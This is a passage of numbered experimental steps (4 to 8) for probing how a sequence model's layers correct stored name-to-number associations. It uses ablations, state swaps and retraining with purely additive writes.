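4. Test the token steps. At the token that gives a name its new number, remove the prediction from one layer's write and let the rest of the network run normally. Compare the effect with that of a random change of the same length. If only the first change moves the answer towards the old number, the model relies on that correction.

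5. Just before the question, swap the layer's state and convolution history with those from a list that differs only in the name's current number. If the answer follows the other list, this state can determine it. If the answer stays the same, other layers may be compensating, so repeat the swap with groups of layers.

6. Test the layer steps on lists in which no name changes its number but many keys overlap. Fit the settings of each candidate algorithm on one set of lists, then compare predictions on longer lists and larger numbers. For the algorithms that survive, change one stored error or value between two layers and check which of them predicts the later activations.

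7. Test the two axes together. Reverse the order of a list without reassignments, which should matter for a single delta-rule layer but not for a stack that has reached the least-squares solution. Then remove the corrections from the lower layers alone, from the upper layers alone and from both. If either half can make up for the other, but removing both does much more harm than the two separate losses combined, the layers are partly duplicating each other's work.

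8. Train new models from scratch with purely additive writes, using the same depth and several random starting points. The earlier edits show what the original network relies on, while the new models show whether a network without token-by-token correction can learn the task equally well.
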